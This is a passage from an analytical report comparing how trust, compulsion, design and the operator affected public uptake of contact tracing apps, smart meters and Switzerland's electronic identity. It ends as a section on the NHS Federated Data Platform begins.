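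The preference for storing contact tracing data centrally may not hold in countries without an NHS. In an American conjoint study described in *Apps Against the Spread* (2020), participants preferred storing the data on phones. *Adoption Rates for Contact Tracing App Configurations in Germany* (Buder, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2020), also a conjoint study, found that the most popular version combined oversight by a public body with strong privacy.

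### England, France and the phone companies

The English health service had already built roughly the app that British respondents liked best. In May 2020 it began a trial on the Isle of Wight of an app that matched contacts on an NHS server. But Apple restricts how apps can use Bluetooth in the background unless they use the system it built with Google. In tests, the NHS app detected about 75 per cent of nearby Android phones and 4 per cent of iPhones. The Apple and Google system detected 99 per cent of both, though it was worse at judging distance.

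On 18 June the UK government abandoned its central app and switched to matching on the phone, as Germany had done in April. The new app launched in England and Wales on 24 September. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Lessons from the App Store* (2023), a review covering 34 countries, explains that central apps needed changes to the phones' operating systems, which Apple and Google refused to make because of concerns about users' privacy. Public refusal did not directly cause either government's switch.

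Apple and Google had an effective veto over the design of contact tracing apps, though they had no constitutional role. *Exploring the Drivers and Barriers to Uptake for Digital Contact Tracing* (Chen and Thio, 2021) puts their combined share of the world's smartphones at 99 per cent. Apps on their system could not collect location data, and governments that used it could not make the app compulsory. These rules probably protected people from some bad schemes. But the companies also decided questions that voters and parliaments might have expected to decide, which is a weakness in input legitimacy however good the rules were.

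France went ahead with its own server. By late June 2020, its app had two million downloads and had sent 14 notifications. The junior minister for digital affairs said tens of thousands of people were uninstalling it every day. *Early Acceptability of a Mobile App for Contact Tracing*, a French survey, adds that the prime minister and two other ministers had not downloaded the app.

France therefore had a central design, an app that barely worked, and leaders who didn't use it. Any of these could explain the 3.3 per cent uptake, so we can't conclude from it that people rejected the central server. The government relaunched the app in October 2020 as TousAntiCovid ("Everyone against Covid"), but only a minority of its users turned on contact tracing.

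Australia's COVIDSafe also relied on a central server, but it had unusually strong legal protection. In May 2020 parliament made it a crime to use the data for other purposes or to force anybody to install the app. Uptake in the Euronews comparison was 26.6 per cent, above Ireland's 26.3 and Germany's 21.7, although both of those countries' apps matched contacts on the phone. That was below the government's target of 40 per cent, but respectable less than two years after a tenth of Australians had opted out of My Health Record. The law may have helped, and so may the launch in April, when people were most afraid. In two years the app found only 17 contacts that human tracers had missed, partly because Australia had few infections for much of that time.

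Australians then used a more intrusive system in far larger numbers. State governments asked people to scan a QR code when they entered a shop or restaurant, which showed the authorities where they had been. In a survey cited by Masel and colleagues, 61.9 per cent said they always checked in, digitally or on paper, and another 26.3 per cent mostly did. This was the same public, with the same history of distrust over health data. The difference was that the check-in was a condition of entry, other people could see who skipped it, and people understood it as a replacement for writing down a name and phone number.

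### Norway and Canada: stopped by officials

Norwegians have long been among the most trusting people in Europe, and their first contact tracing app, Smittestopp, required a lot of trust. From April 2020 it sent Bluetooth contacts and GPS location data to a central server. Norwegians downloaded it about 1.6 million times, in a country of 5.4 million, and around 600,000 people were actively using it in early June.

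On 12 June the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, announced that it intended to ban the app from processing personal data. Infections had fallen and few people were using the app, so the authority no longer thought the benefit justified the intrusion. It also objected to the location tracking and to the lack of an option to agree to contact tracing but not research. The public health institute stopped collecting data within days and deleted what it had. In December it launched a replacement that used the Apple and Google system.

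The Norwegian case shows fairly clearly that people can accept a scheme that is not legitimate. Hundreds of thousands of people were content to use the app, but a regulator found that it failed a legal standard they had probably never thought about. Part of the regulator's reasoning was that too few people used the app for its benefits to justify the intrusion. Chen and Thio give Norway an uptake of 45 to 55 per cent, but the figure is doubtful because their entry seems to mix up two apps. It combines location tracking with the Apple and Google system, which forbids location tracking.

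In July 2020, Canada's federal government launched COVID Alert, which matched contacts on users' phones. The provinces run health care, so each had to join before its residents could report a positive test through the app. Alberta and British Columbia never did. Alberta had already launched an app that gave information to its human contact tracers, and health officials in British Columbia thought the national app's alerts were too vague to help their contact tracers. Residents of those two provinces therefore couldn't report an infection through COVID Alert, even if they trusted the federal government.

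Canadian uptake was low even outside the two missing provinces. Masel and colleagues put the national rate at 8 per cent. Those provinces hold about a quarter of the population, so even if nobody there used the app, the rate in the rest of the country would be only about 11 per cent. The government spent 21 million Canadian dollars on advertising, and concluded in its own evaluation that people downloaded the app less, and stopped using it sooner, because they thought it didn't work.

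### Singapore: from 16 per cent to nearly everybody

Singapore is the usual example of trust producing high uptake. It launched the first national Bluetooth app, TraceTogether, in March 2020, and its public trusts the government highly. Contact records stayed on the phone until a user tested positive, and then the health ministry did the matching. The figures below come from studies that counted in different ways, but the trend is clear.

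| Date | Uptake | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 16% | The voluntary app had been out for two weeks |
| Mid-2020 | Under 25% | Users complained that it drained their batteries |
| November 2020 | Just under 40% | The government was giving out free wearable tokens and had announced compulsory check-ins |
| December 2020 to February 2021 | 65 to 75% | Some large events and high-risk activities required it |
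| April 2021 | 82% | A general check-in rule was about to take effect |

*The Fallibility of Contact-Tracing Apps* (2020) is the source of the 16 per cent uptake figure for Singapore, and pointed out that such low uptake in a country with high trust in government was a bad sign for everyone else. Trust in the government did not grow fivefold in a year, as uptake did. Instead, people without a suitable phone could now get a token, and everyone would soon need the app or a token to go about their lives. Trust may explain why Singaporeans put up with compulsion, but it did not produce high uptake while joining was voluntary. Masel and colleagues, one of whom worked on TraceTogether, say in one place that uptake passed 90 per cent before the app became a condition of entry, and in another that nearly universal use came only afterwards. The other figures support the later date.

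During this rise, Singapore also had the clearest case of function creep among the contact tracing apps. The government had said that the data would be used only for contact tracing, and outsiders repeated this assurance. *A Survey on Contact Tracing* (2020), for instance, said that an infected user's data went only to the health ministry. On 4 January 2021, a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under the ordinary criminal procedure code. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the programme, then confirmed that the police had already used this power in a murder case. He said he had not been thinking of the code when he gave his earlier assurance.

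The design made this possible. People signed up with a phone number and a government identity number, so a code could be linked to a named person. With the Apple and Google system, the police would have found no names on the server, and other apps could not have read the contact log. In Germany, police in Mainz obtained visitors' details in 2021 from Luca, a privately run check-in app that stored visits centrally. The Corona-Warn-App kept no comparable central record.

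In February 2021 Singapore's parliament passed a law in response. It kept police access but limited it to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and rape, and made other uses an offence. Uptake kept rising, but people who objected had a strong reason to stay, because by then they expected to need the app to enter a shop. By Beetham's test the scheme lost legitimacy in January, because the government could not justify police access by what it had led people to believe. The law gave later users honest terms, but millions of people had already joined on the old ones.

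### How much is left for trust?

Chen and Thio compared apps between December 2020 and February 2021. Their ranges mostly reflect downloads. They class Singapore's and Australia's Bluetooth systems as decentralised because contacts stayed on the phone at first. The table below lists both as centralised because health officials did the matching after a positive test.

| Country | Where matching happened | Compulsory? | Uptake |
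|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Server | For some activities | 65–75% |
| Ireland | Phone | No | 45–55% |
| Australia | Server | No | 25–35% |
| Germany | Phone | No | 25–35% |
| United Kingdom | Phone | No | 25–35% |
| France | Server | No | 5–15% |
| South Africa | Phone | No | 0–10% |

Whether an app matched contacts on the phone or on a server doesn't explain the differences in uptake between these countries. Uptake of apps that matched on the phone ranged from almost nobody in South Africa to about half the population in Ireland, and uptake of the server apps varied just as widely. Compulsion explains the differences better. Qatar, which threatened people who didn't install its app with up to three years in prison, reached 85 to 95 per cent. Usefulness also helped. The English and Welsh app gained users because it let them check in to pubs, order tests and get the results.

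Within a country, trust is a good predictor of who adopts a contact tracing app. *Facilitators and barriers to the adoption of mHealth apps*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of trust and adoption, 10 of which reported a link. But several of these measured intentions, which in this field are a poor predictor of behaviour.

The effect also looks too small to account for the differences between countries. If going from no trust to complete trust raises stated willingness by 26 points, two countries whose average trust differs by a quarter of that range should differ by six or seven points. In the Euronews comparison, Ireland and France differed by 23 points. Trust could have a larger effect between countries than between individuals, because a trusted government may get kinder press coverage and people copy their neighbours, but a large part of the gap would remain.

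Scotland and England allow a closer comparison because both launched apps on the Apple and Google system in September 2020. Polls that year showed Scots rating their own government's handling of the pandemic well above the British government's, but Scotland wasn't clearly ahead in uptake. About two million people (36 per cent of the population) downloaded the Scottish app, and 950,000 (17 per cent) used it actively. For England and Wales, the figures were about 35 per cent and 17 to 25 per cent. Trust may have made up for the Scottish app's lack of venue check-in, but either way it didn't have a large effect on uptake.

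Confidence in the state can even discourage people from installing an app. In spring 2020 Israel had both a voluntary app and a compulsory system in which the security service tracked everybody's phone. Toch and Ayalon (2021), in *How mass surveillance can crowd out installations of COVID-19 contact tracing apps*, surveyed 519 Israelis. The odds of having installed the app were 45 per cent lower for each step up the scale of support for the compulsory system. Trust in leaders made no significant difference. People who thought the state was already tracing contacts apparently saw no reason to install the app.

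The strong form of the prior-trust explanation therefore fails on both predictions. Uptake didn't follow the trust ranking, and Singaporeans and Australians responded quite differently to different versions of the same request. The evidence is still consistent with a weaker form, in which trust in a particular operator makes people more likely to believe that an app is safe and works, and so slightly more likely to install it. The calculation above suggests that this effect accounts for several percentage points of difference between countries, compared with tens of points for compulsion.

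The most useful data for replacing that rough estimate would be weekly counts of phones running an app in each local area, compared with surveys of trust in government taken in the same areas before 2020. Everyone in England got the same app on the same day, so neither its design nor its launch date could explain differences between districts. Researchers would have to adjust for age, smartphone ownership and local infections. If trust matters as much as proponents of that explanation believe, use should still be much higher in the most trusting districts. The NHS recorded active use by area, and the government may keep the app's anonymous analytical data for up to 20 years, so researchers could still run this test.

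## Smart meters: what happens when people may not refuse?

Singapore's contact tracing scheme reached nearly everybody only when people began to need it for daily life. Smart meters are a better test of compulsion, because governments have set very different rules for much the same device. Some give households no choice, some let them refuse and some charge them for refusing. If compulsion makes people less accepting, places that forbid refusal should see more protest and end up with fewer working meters.

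### What the readings reveal and what a remote switch does

Appliances draw power in recognisable ways. A kettle uses a lot for a few minutes, while a fridge switches on and off all night. Software can pick out these patterns in a smart meter's readings, which is much easier when the readings are frequent.

*Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2012) describes German experiments in which readings taken every few minutes or seconds were enough to identify a coffee machine, a toaster and a television. If somebody watched a film of 90 minutes or more, the researchers could often work out which channel was on by comparing the television's changing power use with the broadcast schedule. Quarter-hourly readings show less, but they can still reveal a month of meals before dawn, which suggests that a household is observing Ramadan. Daily totals are enough to show when a house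 is empty.

It therefore matters how often the readings leave the home. Van Aubel and Poll, in *Smart metering in the Netherlands*, explain that a Dutch meter provides a reading every ten seconds through a socket that only equipment in the house can use. The network company, which runs the local wires, can fetch at most one reading for each quarter-hour. The meter stores those readings for ten days and daily totals for 40 days. There is no central database, so the company has to fetch data from the meter each time a supplier needs a reading.

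Many smart meters also contain a switch that lets a company remotely cut off a household that has not paid. Italian network companies first reduce a non-payer's supply to a small fraction of its normal capacity and disconnect later. In Great Britain, a supplier can remotely turn an ordinary smart meter into a prepayment meter, which stops the supply when the credit runs out. Early in 2023 journalists reported that agents had forced their way into vulnerable customers' homes to fit prepayment meters, and the regulator asked suppliers to suspend both the forced visits and the remote switching to prepayment. When a company acts remotely, there is no engineer at the door who might notice that somebody depends on medical equipment.

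An attacker who gained control of such switches could also black out many homes at once. Dutch network companies therefore dropped the switch when they began installing meters on a large scale, and disabled it in older meters with a software update where they could.

### The Netherlands: from prison sentences to a right to refuse

In 2007 the Dutch government proposed to put a smart meter in all seven million homes and small businesses. Officials wanted to make the meters compulsory because they expected a rollout left to the market to reach no more than 30 per cent, according to *SmartRegions* (van Elburg, 2011), a paper by an employee of a Dutch government agency. Under the bills sent to parliament in 2008, refusing a meter would be an economic offence, punishable by a fine of up to €17,000 or up to six months in prison. The network company would collect gas readings every hour and electricity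 readings every 15 minutes.

The data protection authority objected that the bills gave no proper legal ground for passing on such detailed data. The minister then required the customer's consent before suppliers could see hourly or quarter-hourly readings, although they would still get daily ones. That satisfied the authority, and the lower house passed the bills in July 2008.

The main consumer organisation, Consumentenbond, thought this covered only part of the problem. It paid two legal scholars, Cuijpers and Koops, to test the bills against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and the home. A government may interfere with that right only if the interference is provided for by law, serves a listed interest such as economic well-being, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The scholars found that the bills failed on necessity because the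 government hadn't shown that compulsory meters and frequent readings met a pressing need, or that something less intrusive wouldn't work. A display in the home, for instance, could help people save energy without any readings leaving the house. The government also had too little evidence on energy fraud to justify a remote switch in every home.

Cuijpers and Koops may be generous about the influence of their own report, but van Elburg, writing from the government's side, also calls it a critical moment. The Senate debated the bills in March and April 2009. The compulsion and the prison term alarmed senators most. The minister said she would handle refusals "in a practical way" but would not rule out prosecution. The Senate can't amend a bill, so it made her promise a new one by threatening to reject the bills. Two years later it rejected the national patient record.

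The revised law, passed in February 2011, gave each household four choices. It could keep its old meter or have a smart meter with remote reading switched off. It could also let the network company read a smart meter only for limited purposes, such as the annual bill, a house move or a two-monthly summary, or agree to more frequent readings. Hoepman (2011), in *Opt-in, now that's clever!*, objected that this was still an opt-out scheme, because new meters arrived with remote reading on. He also pointed out that a meter that was administratively "off" might still respond if somebody else queried it.

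By the end of 2016 nearly three million Dutch households had a smart meter. In 2017 about 10 per cent of consumers refused one, and 2 per cent had remote reading switched off, according to Van Aubel and Poll. Officials had feared that only 30 per cent would take one without compulsion, but they had assumed that customers would have to seek out a meter. Under the 2011 law the network company offered one to everybody and arranged for an engineer to visit, so getting a meter became the default, though households could still refuse. Compulsion was therefore less necessary than the government had believed, and proposing it had delayed the rollout by two years.

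### The Netherlands makes the meter compulsory again

On 1 January 2026, a new Energy Act ended the right to keep an old meter. In a reply to parliament, the climate minister said that people who object to remote reading can have it switched off or choose a digital meter that sends nothing (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2026). They then have to report their own readings. People must therefore accept the new equipment but can still refuse to send data, which answers most of the privacy objection of 2009.

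Network companies are writing to the remaining households neighbourhood by neighbourhood. If a household makes no appointment within six weeks, the company must pass its details to an inspectorate, the RDI. According to RDI's *Vervanging oude energiemeter* (2026), a household without solar panels pays €100 each time the inspectorate finds the old meter still there, up to €300. A household with panels pays €550 each time, up to €1,650, and the procedure can then start again. The inspectorate bases these sums on what people gain by delaying, so it estimates that delay is worth more than five times as much to households with solar panels.

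Households with solar panels gain from old meters because the dial turns backwards when they export power, so each exported unit cancels one bought at the full retail price. A new meter counts the two flows separately, and from January 2027 Dutch law no longer lets households offset one against the other. Suppose a home exports 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and power costs 25 cents to buy but earns only 5 cents when sold. Keeping the old meter would be worth €400 a year (2,000 × €0.20). Some households are resisting for this reason, as NL Times' *Dutch households refusing smart meters face fines up to €1,650* (2026) reported, so better data protection would not change their minds.

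About half a million homes still had a dial meter at the start of 2026, according to Drimble's *Inspectie stuurt weigeraars van de digitale meter een dwangsom* (2026). Hart van Nederland's *Weigeraars digitale energiemeter riskeren dwangsom van 1.650 euro* (2026) gave the same number for households with solar panels that refuse to change. Both can be right only if every household that still has a dial meter also has solar panels and is refusing to change, which is very unlikely. *New energy meters still available free of charge*, a letter from the network company Liander during the voluntary period, was addressed both to people who had declined and to people who may have been out when the engineer called. The country has roughly eight million connections, so half a million old meters is about 6 per cent, and the share of households that actually refuse must be smaller.

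### Network companies and suppliers as installers

Where people may not refuse a meter, the share of homes that have one mostly measures the installer's effort. In the table below, the figures for Finland and Germany come from *Smart meter roll-out across the EU-27 and Norway in 2024* (2025) by ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators. The British figure covers gas and electricity meters in homes and small businesses.

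| Country | Who installs the meter | May a household refuse? | Share with a smart meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Network company | No | More than 95% |
| Finland | Network company | No general right | 99% (2024) |
| France | Network company | No, and holdouts pay a fee | More than 90% |
| Netherlands | Network company | Only the remote reading, since 2026 | 94% at most (start of 2026) |
| Great Britain | Energy supplier | Yes | 71% of meters (end of 2025) |
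| Germany | Metering operator, usually the local network company | Not if the operator decides to install one | 2% (2024) |

Italy was the first to install smart meters. Enel, the former state monopoly, began replacing its customers' meters in 2001, mainly to save on visits and catch theft, and had changed around 30 million by the middle of the decade. The regulator did not require all network companies to do the same until 2006, so people had hardly any public policy to oppose until most of the meters were in place. The early meters also revealed little, since for most homes the company collected monthly totals in a few price bands. Finland's meters record electricity use every hour. A 2009 decree required network companies to fit them for at least 80 per cent of customers by the end of 2013, and the companies went well beyond that. Many Finns have since bought electricity at prices that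 change by the hour, which gives them a direct use for the readings.

In Great Britain each energy supplier must offer its own customers a smart meter, which they can decline for free. The government originally planned to finish the rollout by 2020. *Smart Meter Statistics in Great Britain* (2026), from the energy ministry, DESNZ, shows that 71 per cent of meters were smart or advanced at the end of 2025, but only 65 per cent were working as they should. DESNZ's *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026) shows that the large suppliers replaced 3.3 per cent of the remaining 15 million old meters in three months, or about half a million. At that rate the job would take another seven and a half years. Half of the installations that quarter replaced meters that were already smart.

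Great Britain and the Netherlands (before 2026) are useful to compare because both let people refuse a smart meter, yet the Dutch rollout got much further. In the Netherlands, a network company can work through a street and fit meters that stay in use whichever supplier each household chooses. In Great Britain, several suppliers may have customers in the same street, and each has to persuade its own. Many early British meters also lost their smart functions when a customer changed supplier. People may be warier of a supplier's motives, because it has more to sell. However, the British technical problems would have slowed a network company as well, and the 29 per cent without a smart meter did not necessarily all refuse one.

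Germany shows that a network company is not enough to get smart meters installed widely. A 2013 study for the government concluded that equipping everybody would not pay off for small consumers, so the law concentrates on homes that use a lot of power or have solar panels, heat pumps or car chargers. Strict security certification delayed the equipment, and in 2021 a court suspended the obligation because the available meters did not meet the legal requirements. German households can't legally block an installation, but most have never been offered one. Operators were supposed to have equipped 20 per cent of the compulsory cases by the end of 2025, and 488 of the 813 operators missed that target, according to Heise's *Smart meter rollout*. One large operator, Westnetz, reached 34.8 per cent. All the operators work under the same law and with the same public, so Germany's low figure reflects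 the operators and the rules rather than public resistance.

France had the loudest dispute. The network company Enedis began installing its Linky meter at the end of 2015. Hundreds of town councils passed motions against it, citing health, privacy and cost, until the highest administrative court ruled in 2019 that councils had no power to block it. Residents whose meter was indoors could still keep the engineer out, and the regulator later allowed Enedis to charge them for manual readings. Enedis finished the main rollout in 2021. Compulsory installation met a great deal of protest in France and hardly any in Italy, but both countries ended up with a smart meter in nearly every home.

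### Paying to refuse in North America

North American regulators have often compromised by letting people refuse a smart meter for a fee. In California, customers of Pacific Gas and Electric began to complain in 2009 that new meters had inflated their bills. Independent testers working for the state regulator found the meters accurate and attributed the complaints to a hot summer, price rises and poor customer service. Some local governments tried to ban the meters, largely because of the radio signals. In 2012 the regulator let customers have an analogue meter for $75 and then $10 a month, with lower charges for people on low incomes. It later limited the monthly fee to three years. Roughly 1 per cent of customers took the offer.

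Three Canadian provinces used similar equipment in the same years and set different rules.

| Province | Rule on refusal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | None allowed at first; from 2013 about C$32 a month to keep the old meter | Some 60,000 holdouts, about 3% of customers, most of whom gave way after the fees came in |
| Quebec | Allowed from the regulator's approval in 2012, at C$17 a month, cut to C$5 in 2014 | Around half a per cent opted out |
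| Ontario | None allowed | Nearly every home has one; years of complaints about bills |

British Columbia and Quebec make the closest comparison, because in each, one province-owned company supplies electricity to almost everyone. British Columbia's government wrote the programme into law in 2010, exempted it from the usual review by the utilities commission, and set a deadline of the end of 2012. The province's municipalities voted for a moratorium in 2011, but the government let customers opt out only when tens of thousands still refused. Quebec's regulator held hearings first and made the right to refuse part of its approval. The provincial assembly then asked the company not to penalise people who refused, and the regulator cut the fee for refusing.

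Quebec had fewer refusers than British Columbia, even after refusing became cheap. This suggests that offering a way out early reassures people more than it encourages them to refuse, and there was a hint of the same in the British survey on patient data. The figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because the 60,000 people in British Columbia paid nothing when they refused, while Quebec's half a per cent includes only people willing to fill in a form and pay.

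Fees clearly reduce refusals. About 10 per cent of Dutch consumers refused when it cost nothing, against roughly 1 per cent in California, where it cost $10 a month. Some of the difference must be people who didn't object strongly enough to pay, and some must be people who couldn't afford to. A regulator can justify a fee that covers the cost of sending someone to read the meter, but the number of people who pay it is a poor measure of how many object.

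Ontario, which did not let people refuse, had its worst trouble over money. The province's auditor general found in 2014 that the programme had cost nearly C$2 billion, about twice the original estimate, and had delivered few of its promised savings. Hydro One, the largest network company, switched to a new billing system during the same period, and more than 10,000 people complained to the ombudsman about its bills. In 2016 Hydro One had to stop relying on remote readings for about 36,000 rural customers because the signal was too weak.

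### Privacy, radio waves, bills and cost

Opponents of smart meters often campaign together, but they want different things, and a remedy for one complaint may do nothing for the others.

Limits on readings answer the privacy objection, and the Dutch choices did this well enough that consumer and privacy groups welcomed the 2011 law. The objection could return if the readings acquired a new purpose. In a study of network charges that vary with the time of use, the consultancy CE Delft (2026) found that up to 15 per cent of Dutch consumers would consider switching off their meter's transmission. Only 2 per cent had done so in 2017, though people often don't do what they say they would consider.

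Data limits do not address the concerns of people who fear radio waves. Public health bodies have found that exposure from smart meters is far below safety limits. Linky met strong health objections even though it sends its readings along the power cable rather than by radio. In 2020 a French appeal court ordered Enedis to fit filters for a small group of people who reported sensitivity to electromagnetic fields, without requiring proof that the meter had made them ill. Concessions like this cost little because few people ask for them. A meter with its transmitter switched off satisfies both this group and the privacy campaigners, but a wired meter that sends data every quarter of an hour would satisfy only the first group.

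Worries about bills call for accurate meters and quick corrections. One in five Dutch refusers in 2017 cited press reports of inaccurate meters as a reason. A University of Twente laboratory study had found that year that some electronic meters recorded several times the true consumption when connected to certain dimmers and lamps. In Great Britain, Citizens Advice (2026), a consumer charity, reported that 1.2 million households with smart meters had not been getting accurate bills, and that smart meter faults were the most common reason for complaints to suppliers that year. These households had accepted their meters voluntarily, so compulsion can't have caused their complaints, and their neighbours hear about the problems before deciding whether to accept a meter.

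The cost objection is about who pays and who gains. France's national audit office criticised Linky in 2018 because Enedis received most of the benefit and households little. Dutch owners of solar panels have a similar complaint, since they lose money as soon as the new meter is installed. Netbeheer Nederland (2025), the network companies' association, defends the change by arguing that a meter has to measure supply and feed-in separately. That is a fair reason to replace the meter, but it does not compensate the owners for their loss.

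A newer objection is about who makes the equipment. In late 2025 Dutch newspapers reported that parts for about four million new meters would come from a Chinese company. The climate minister told parliament in February 2026 that the company's share was 60 per cent of nearly eight million measuring modules for the next generation of meters. She said that this part only measures consumption, cannot switch off the power and does not handle communication. She declined to publish the audits behind these claims because they contain commercial information. Households must therefore rely on checks that neither they nor their members of parliament can read, which weakens the scheme's throughput legitimacy however sound the checks are.

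### Does compulsion work if it comes early?

One reading of this history is that compulsion works when a trusted network company acts before opposition has formed. In Italy and Finland, the companies had finished or nearly finished installing meters before the public learned what frequent readings could reveal. The Dutch government announced a plan that included a prison term for refusing a meter, and parliament then debated it for two years, which gave campaigners a target and time to organise.

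Trust in public institutions is a doubtful explanation for why people accepted smart meters. Italians have for years reported much less confidence in their institutions than Finns, but both countries installed the meters in nearly every home without a national row. Italians may have trusted their electricity company, Enel, more than the state. In that case, Italy's result would not show whether high general trust mattered in Finland, and we would need surveys from before 2001 of what customers thought of Enel.

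Opposition formed in France and British Columbia while meters were still being installed, but the installers carried on and reached almost everybody. The outcome was different in the Netherlands because the Senate could block the legislation. French town councils wanted to stop Linky, the French smart meter, but lacked the power. These cases fit an explanation based on who holds a veto better than any based on public feeling. Compulsory meters get installed whether or not people like them, unless somebody with a veto shares their objection.

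Installing meters quickly also has a drawback that installation figures don't show. A household that received a meter before anyone explained what it could record has not really accepted it, and may object later if the company starts collecting more data. Italy's second generation of meters, which Enel's network company began to install in 2017, records electricity use every 15 minutes. There has been little protest so far, which suggests either that Italians are content with the change or that few have noticed it.

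The Dutch letters could show why the remaining holdouts have no smart meter. Network companies are sending them neighbourhood by neighbourhood through 2026 and 2027, and every household must choose between a smart meter and one that sends no data. If a large share of the holdouts without solar panels chose the meter that sends no data, that would mean privacy was behind many of the earlier refusals. If most take the smart meter, they had probably been out, hadn't answered or didn't care. The inspectorate and the network companies already hold these figures and could publish them by area.

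That would explain the refusals but not the effect of compulsion. To measure that effect, a network company in a country that still allows refusal could send two versions of its appointment letter to streets chosen at random, each stating the law correctly. One would give only the date of the engineer's visit. The other would put the right to refuse in the first line, with a telephone number. If explicit choice lowers installation by only a few percentage points, governments gain little by taking the choice away. A year later, the company should ask both groups whether they trust it with their readings, and count how many people have restricted them. If trust fell among people who learned only afterwards that they could have refused, that would be a harm that installation figures would not show.

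## Digital identity and hospital data: does it matter who runs the scheme?

The Dutch and British smart meter rollouts differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of who ran them. Switzerland is a better test because it voted twice within five years on an electronic identity, first one provided by private companies and then one provided by the state. England provides a second test, since its health service kept control of hospital data but hired Palantir, an American software company with many critics, to supply the system that connects the data.

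### Switzerland votes twice

An electronic identity (e-ID) proves online who somebody is, as an identity card does at a counter. Under Switzerland's first e-ID law, the federal government would have checked each applicant's identity and confirmed it to a private company, which would have issued the e-ID. The likely issuers included financial companies and health insurers (Sperlich, *Switzerland*). Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and 64.4 per cent of voters rejected the law on 7 March 2021. It lost in every canton (SwissCommunity, *The "electronic identity" had no chance at the ballot box*, 2021).

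Within days, members of six parties from left to right submitted identical motions for a state-run e-ID, according to digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes digital technology. Parliament passed a new law in December 2024. Opponents forced another referendum, and on 28 September 2025 50.4 per cent voted yes, 15 points more than in 2021. The Swiss government's *e-ID Act*, an official summary, attributes the first defeat mainly to the private issuers. But several other things had also changed between the two votes.

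| | March 2021 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Private companies | Federal government |
| Where the data are stored | Centrally | On the user's phone |
| Role of the critics | Fought the finished law | Advised on the new one from 2021 |
| Main parties against | Social Democrats, Greens, Green Liberals | Swiss People's Party |
| Other votes that day | Face coverings, trade with Indonesia | Property tax |

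The new law also limits what an e-ID reveals, so someone buying wine can prove that she is old enough without showing her date of birth. In Swissinfo's *How digital civil society helped shape the Swiss e-ID* (2025), Erik Schönenberger of the campaign group Digital Society recalls that the two sides fought each other on the Sunday of the first vote and sat down together the next day. The government invited critics to a consultation that autumn and asked for comments on a draft law in 2022. Schönenberger's group, which had never objected to an e-ID as such, opposed the first law and supported the second.

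The campaign against the first law attacked both the issuing of digital IDs by private companies and the central storage of data, according to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums. So the results alone can't show which mattered more to voters.

### How much of the swing was about the issuer?

The federal chancellery pays the research institute gfs.bern to survey people after national votes. The figures below come from two of these surveys, *VOX-Analyse März 2021* (2021), with 3,070 respondents, and *VOX-Analyse September 2025* (2025), with 3,319.

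| Supporters of | Yes in 2021 | Yes in 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 14% | 67% | +53 |
| Social Democrats | 18% | 69% | +51 |
| Green Liberals | 43% | 79% | +36 |
| FDP (centre-right) | 50% | 62% | +12 |
| The Centre | 49% | 53% | +4 |
| Swiss People's Party (right) | 46% | 24% | −22 |

Weighted by group size, the gains among the first three parties' supporters added about 17 points to the national vote, and the fall among People's Party supporters subtracted about 5. Smaller gains elsewhere account for the rest of the swing.

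The Greens, Social Democrats and Green Liberals had all campaigned against the first law, so the change of issuer probably explains much of their supporters' change of mind. Of the people who voted no in 2021, 47 per cent gave a first reason that concerned private companies. They said the state should issue an e-ID, companies would hold the data, or they distrusted business. Another 21 per cent mentioned data security or digitalisation but not companies, and most of the rest gave no reason. If the people who switched had the same mix of reasons, the new issuer explains about two thirds of the 17 points, or roughly 12.

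That estimate could easily be several points off in either direction. Some people who complained about companies may really have been worried about central data storage, and others may have followed their party without thinking much about either issue. Nobody asked how they would have voted on a state e-ID with central storage.

Even so, many people who wanted a state issuer rejected the state's scheme. In 2025, 76 per cent of voters, including 67 per cent of those who voted no, agreed that a state solution was preferable to depending on technology companies. Before the first vote, a survey that Sperlich cites had found 87 per cent in favour of a digital identity, mostly from the state, but barely half of voters accepted one when the state offered it.

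The change of issuer seems to have won over mainly people who already trusted the authorities. The yes share rose from 47 to 79 per cent among those with very high trust in the federal data protection commissioner, but fell from 22 to 16 per cent among those with little trust. Some people may have said they trusted the commissioner because they liked the law, but gfs.bern's *2. SRG trend survey on the federal referendum of 28 September 2025* (2025), conducted before the vote, also found that trust in state institutions was the main dividing line. The effect of who runs the scheme is hard to separate from the effect of trust here, because replacing companies with the state helps only with people who trust the state more than the companies.

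Keeping the data on phones reassured the public less than it reassured campaigners. In 2021, 16 per cent of no voters said first that the data would not be secure. In 2025, 26 per cent of a smaller group of no voters gave poor data protection standards as their main reason. As a share of everyone who voted, that is a rise from about 10 to 13 per cent. The institute categorised the answers slightly differently each time, so the small rise may mean nothing, but the fear clearly did not go away when the design improved.

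The cantons split too, with eight of the 26 voting yes (Zurich, Geneva, Vaud, Basel-City, Lucerne, Zug, Fribourg and Ticino). The issuer and the safeguards were the same everywhere, so they can't explain why neighbouring cantons voted differently. gfs.bern found a clear divide between town and country, with majorities in the big cities deciding the result. Swissinfo's *Five lessons from Swiss voters' acceptance of e-ID* adds that the property tax vote on the same day brought out conservative homeowners in rural areas, who also rejected the e-ID. That fits the turnout, which was 64 per cent among homeowners and 39 per cent among tenants, a much wider gap than in other recent votes. If the property tax vote did add to the no vote in this way, the 15-point swing understates how far opinion had moved.

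Swiss citizens living abroad, for whom an online identity is especially useful, voted 63.9 per cent in favour of the e-ID. Without them the yes share would have been 50.14 per cent, according to SwissCommunity's *Switzerland to introduce e-ID*. According to Le News, a change to an ordinary law needs only a majority of voters, while a change to the constitution also needs a majority of cantons. The same votes would have defeated the e-ID if it had required a constitutional amendment.

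### What Palantir supplies to English hospitals

A hospital usually keeps its information in several computer systems that do not connect. To schedule an operation, staff may have to look up what the patient needs in one system and find a free operating theatre in another. The Federated Data Platform shows the contents of these systems together, without copying everything into one national database (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for members of parliament). Hospitals use it to manage waiting lists, fill theatres and organise discharges.

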